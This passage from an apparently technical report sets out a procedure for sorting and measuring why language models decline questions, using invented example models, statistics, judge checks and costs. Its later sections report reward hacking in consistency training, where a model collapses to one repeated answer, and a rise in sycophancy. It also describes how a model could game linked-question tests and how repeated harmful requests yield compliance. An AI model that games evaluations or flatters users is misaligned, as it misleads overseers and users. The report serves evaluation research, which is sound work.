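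3. Run a forced rerun on the steadily declined questions, again 20 times each. Leave out refusals.
4. Ask about the negation of each of those claims, also 20 times and without the option of declining.
5. Check the judge. A person labels a random sample of replies from every category without seeing the judge's labels.

Some evidence from inside models supports keeping the labels in step 1 separate. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal pattern for each of three reasons to decline: the question is unclear, the model lacks knowledge, or an answer would conflict with human values. Altering these patterns changed whether the models declined. However, the paper covers only two small models, and the three patterns share some structure.

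The evaluator should also keep separate counts for each wording in step 2, since pooled counts can make a model that reacts to the wording look undecided.

### Two models that decline equally often

In this invented example, both models decline 40 of the 100 questions on the first run, so an ordinary benchmark would report the same figure for both. The remaining steps sort those 40 questions as follows:

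| Category | What the evaluator finds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The first reply cites a rule or policy | 3 | 3 |
| Evasion | The first reply takes no position and admits no ignorance | 1 | 1 |
| Unstable declining | Fewer than 16 of 20 replies are abstentions | 4 | 8 |
| Contradictory linked answers | The model accepts both the claim and its negation, or rejects both, in at least 16 of 20 forced runs each | 2 | 13 |
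| Declining despite a reliable answer | It is right about both in at least 16 of 20 forced runs each | 6 | 5 |
| Steady uncertainty | Its forced answers to the claim, the negation or both are split more evenly than 16 to 4 | 22 | 8 |
| Unresolved | It is wrong about both in at least 16 of 20 forced runs each | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 40 | 40 |

Model A mostly declines when it has no settled answer. Model B's largest group is claims on which its forced answers conflict. MASK's "no belief" label could cover most of either column.

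The evaluator can then report these rates:

| Rate | Counted questions | Denominator | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-answer rate | Declined on the first run, for any reason | All questions | 40/100 (40%) | 40/100 (40%) |
| Abstention rate | Abstentions on the first run | All questions | 36/100 (36%) | 36/100 (36%) |
| Instability rate | Unstable declining | Abstentions on the first run | 4/36 (11%) | 8/36 (22%) |
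| Uncertainty rate | Steady uncertainty | Steadily declined questions | 22/32 (69%) | 8/28 (29%) |
| Contradiction rate | Contradictory linked answers | Steadily declined questions | 2/32 (6%) | 13/28 (46%) |
| Forced accuracy | Right about both claim and negation | Steady forced answers that don't conflict | 6/8 (75%) | 5/7 (71%) |

The last row is a check on the label "reliable answer". A steady answer can still be a guess, because a model with a credence of 0.6 may pick the likelier side every time. Pure guesses would be wrong about half the time, so Model A's two wrong answers suggest that about two of its six right ones were lucky.

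The contradiction count also needs a check, because an uncertain model that tends to agree could accept both a claim and its negation in every forced run. The coloured-ball questions described earlier can reveal this tendency, and the conjunction test avoids forced answers.

The sorting rule can also miss conflicts. A model that always accepts a claim but accepts its negation half the time counts as uncertain under this rule, even though those two rates don't fit together well. An evaluator who collects probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can measure how large such conflicts are, using Potash's correction for noise.

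These rates describe only the questions the model declined on the first run. A model that declines a question half the time has an even chance of answering it on that run, so Model B probably has roughly eight more unstable questions among the 60 it answered, in addition to the eight it declined. Step 2 would find them because it repeats all 100 questions. To find contradictions among the answered questions, the evaluator would also have to ask about their negations.

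### How many runs are enough?

If a model declines a question in five of ten runs, the 95% interval for its underlying rate of declining is about 24% to 76%. This is a Wilson interval, which Larsen uses for shares of unstable requests. It assumes that the runs are independent and share one underlying rate.

| Declined | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 10 of 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
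| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

Ten runs are too few to tell whether a model declines a third of the time or two thirds. But if it declines in all ten, we can rule out that it usually answers. A few runs are also enough to detect a large difference between wordings. If a model abstains in all five runs with one wording and in none of five with another, the intervals for its abstention rates are 57% to 100% and 0% to 43%, which don't overlap.

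Larsen's figures look more encouraging because they concern an easier question, whether a few runs can identify the model's usual response. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label from a single run matched the most common label over 20 runs for 92.5% of harmful requests. Three runs raised this to 95.1% and ten to 97.8%. But the smaller samples came from the same 20 runs, which inflates the match, and a match was likely anyway because the model refused most of these requests nearly every time. Three runs may be enough to find the usual response to a request, but they give only a very rough estimate of how often the response changes.

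Any cut-off will misclassify some questions. A model that declines a question 70% of the time has about a 24% chance of declining it at least 16 times in 20, which would count as steady. Larsen describes the 0.8 cut-off for instability as somewhat arbitrary. Moving it from 0.7 to 0.9 raised the share of requests that counted as unstable from 8.6% to 17.8% for Qwen 3 8B. The evaluator should therefore publish the counts for each question so that others can apply a different cut-off.

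The number of questions also affects how precise these rates are. In the example, the intervals for the contradiction rate are 2% to 20% for Model A and 30% to 64% for Model B, so the models clearly differ on that measure. The intervals for the instability rate overlap (4% to 25% and 12% to 38%). The interval for Model A's forced accuracy is 41% to 93%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

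For Model A, the procedure takes 3,280 prompts: 2,000 for the repeats and 640 each for the forced claims and their negations. Potash spent about $4 on 1,590 prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol, $18 on the same prompts to Claude Opus 5.5 and $70 on Grok 4.7. At those rates, the procedure would cost about $8, $36 and $145 on the three models. Most of the difference comes from how much each model reasons and what its provider charges. Longer questions and the human checks would add to the cost.

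### What forcing and repeating can change

Rerunning a declined question with a prompt that requires an answer changes the task, because the prompt implies that an answer exists. The evaluator can estimate this effect by also using the new prompt on some questions that the model chose to answer. If the new prompt changes many of those answers, the forced answers to the declined questions are poor evidence about why the model declined.

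The forced rerun should exclude refusals made on policy grounds. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and then complies under pressure, the rerun has produced dangerous text and shown that pressure can overcome the rule, but not that the model was uncertain.

Repetition carries some of the same risk. Larsen found 454 pairs of a model and a harmful request in which the model fully complied in at least one of 20 runs. For these pairs, the median number of attempts needed to get a harmful reply was two, and 69% would be expected to produce one within five attempts. Evaluators who repeat harmful requests should therefore restrict access to the replies. They can study a refusal policy more safely with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

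### Checking the judge

A high rate of agreement between judge models can be misleading when one label is very common. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies, but most were refusals. Judges that assigned labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The judges most often disagreed over replies that one called refusals and the other called partial compliance.

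Larsen's judge also gave some identical replies different labels, probably in part because it ran at its provider's default temperature. Setting the temperature to zero and giving identical replies a single label would remove some of this inconsistency, but it wouldn't correct a label that is consistently wrong. Larsen recommends having people label a subset of the replies.

That subset has to be fairly large. If a person checks 50 replies and finds two errors, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the interval around that estimate runs from about 1% to 13%. Sampling within each category helps ensure that the subset includes enough rare replies, such as evasions. The evaluator should also check any program that extracts answers from the text. When Potash changed the rules for finding the final number in a reply, the recorded value changed for 125 answers from Claude Haiku 5.5 and four from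 GLM 5.3. Potash then checked all of them by hand.

### What each result calls for

If a model is steadily uncertain, the most useful next step is to give it more information, such as a document or web search results. Running it again without new information would probably leave it just as uncertain. In the example, adding information would address 22 of Model A's 40 non-answers but only 8 of Model B's.

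When a model's answers are unstable, the system should ask the question several times in different wordings, then use the most common answer or average the probabilities. This gives a steadier result, though not necessarily a correct one. If the changes come entirely from the wording, repeating one wording won't help.

Neither remedy suits persistent incoherence, because more runs reproduce the conflict and new evidence may strengthen the model's case for both sides. A document stating the bridge's opening date could settle that question, but it wouldn't fix how the model handles other claims and their negations. The developer has to find the source of the conflict or avoid relying on the model's judgement for such questions.

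Breaking a question into parts isn't a general solution either. In Potash's test, the probability implied by a model's answers to the parts was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of all questions, depending on the model. Asking related questions in one prompt may help more, as it did for one model in Andrews and Sarkar's test, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

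When a model declines despite having a reliable answer, the developer can change the prompt or lower the confidence threshold for answering. The developer should then test the new setting on a fresh set of questions, because a lower threshold will also let through more mistakes.

### Why a consistency score is a risky training target

A developer might train a model to improve its scores on these tests, and experiments with a simpler consistency reward show how that can go wrong. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems without giving it the correct answers. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and an attempt earned a reward if it matched the most common answer.

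The model improved at first, and at its best it was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training. But when it trained on one large set of problems, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. By then, the model was producing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Always giving the same answer earns the full reward because the model's attempts always agree.

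*From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder version of this in Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers became much more consistent without a matching gain in accuracy. Consistency training can also reinforce other faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), several methods that select or score outputs for consistency made models more sycophantic (more inclined to tell users what they want to hear). Training on the model's own outputs without that selection had almost no effect on sycophancy. But some consistency methods reduced other bad behaviour, so the effect depends on what the model already tends to do.

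It may also depend on what the model has already learned. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models trained on math and science with rewards based on their own outputs improved on new problems, while Llama models generally didn't. They attribute this difference to how much relevant material was in the models' earlier training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without correct answers works.

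Linked questions are harder to game than repeated questions, because a model that answers "yes" to everything contradicts itself on every negation. But a model could learn to accept every plain claim and reject every claim containing "not". It would never contradict itself on these pairs, and if half the plain claims were true, it would be right half the time. Evaluators can make this strategy harder by keeping the linked questions private, varying their logical form and reporting accuracy alongside the contradiction rate.

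### What people infer from a non-answer

Users see a model's individual replies rather than a table of rates. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how 599 American adults respond to such replies. Each participant read 18 questions with prepared answers, some correct and some false. For four of the five groups, two or four of the replies were "I am unable to answer that question" or a close variant. The study calls these replies refusals, but they are abstentions as this report uses the term.

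Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with abstentions. They rated false answers as less accurate than correct ones, but still preferred false answers to abstentions. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on human preferences could therefore reward guessing.

Participants interpreted an abstention as doubt about that particular question. They rated the system's other answers as no more accurate or confident than answers from a system that never declined, so they didn't infer that it was being selective. Users may give a model little credit for declining only when it is likely to be wrong, unless someone tells them how accurate its remaining answers are.

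Some participants also saw a reason for each abstention, either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When two of the 18 replies were abstentions, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were abstentions, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 wasn't statistically significant. Which of the two reasons participants saw made no detectable difference.

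This is only indirect evidence about how people would respond to a label that separates uncertainty from incoherence. "Conflicting information" suggests a disagreement between sources, not between the model's answers. The researchers also assigned the reasons without examining any model's state, and they measured ratings rather than what participants did next. A user who learns that a model lacks information might look for a document, while one who learns that its answers conflict might stop asking it questions, even if both found the reply equally unsatisfying.
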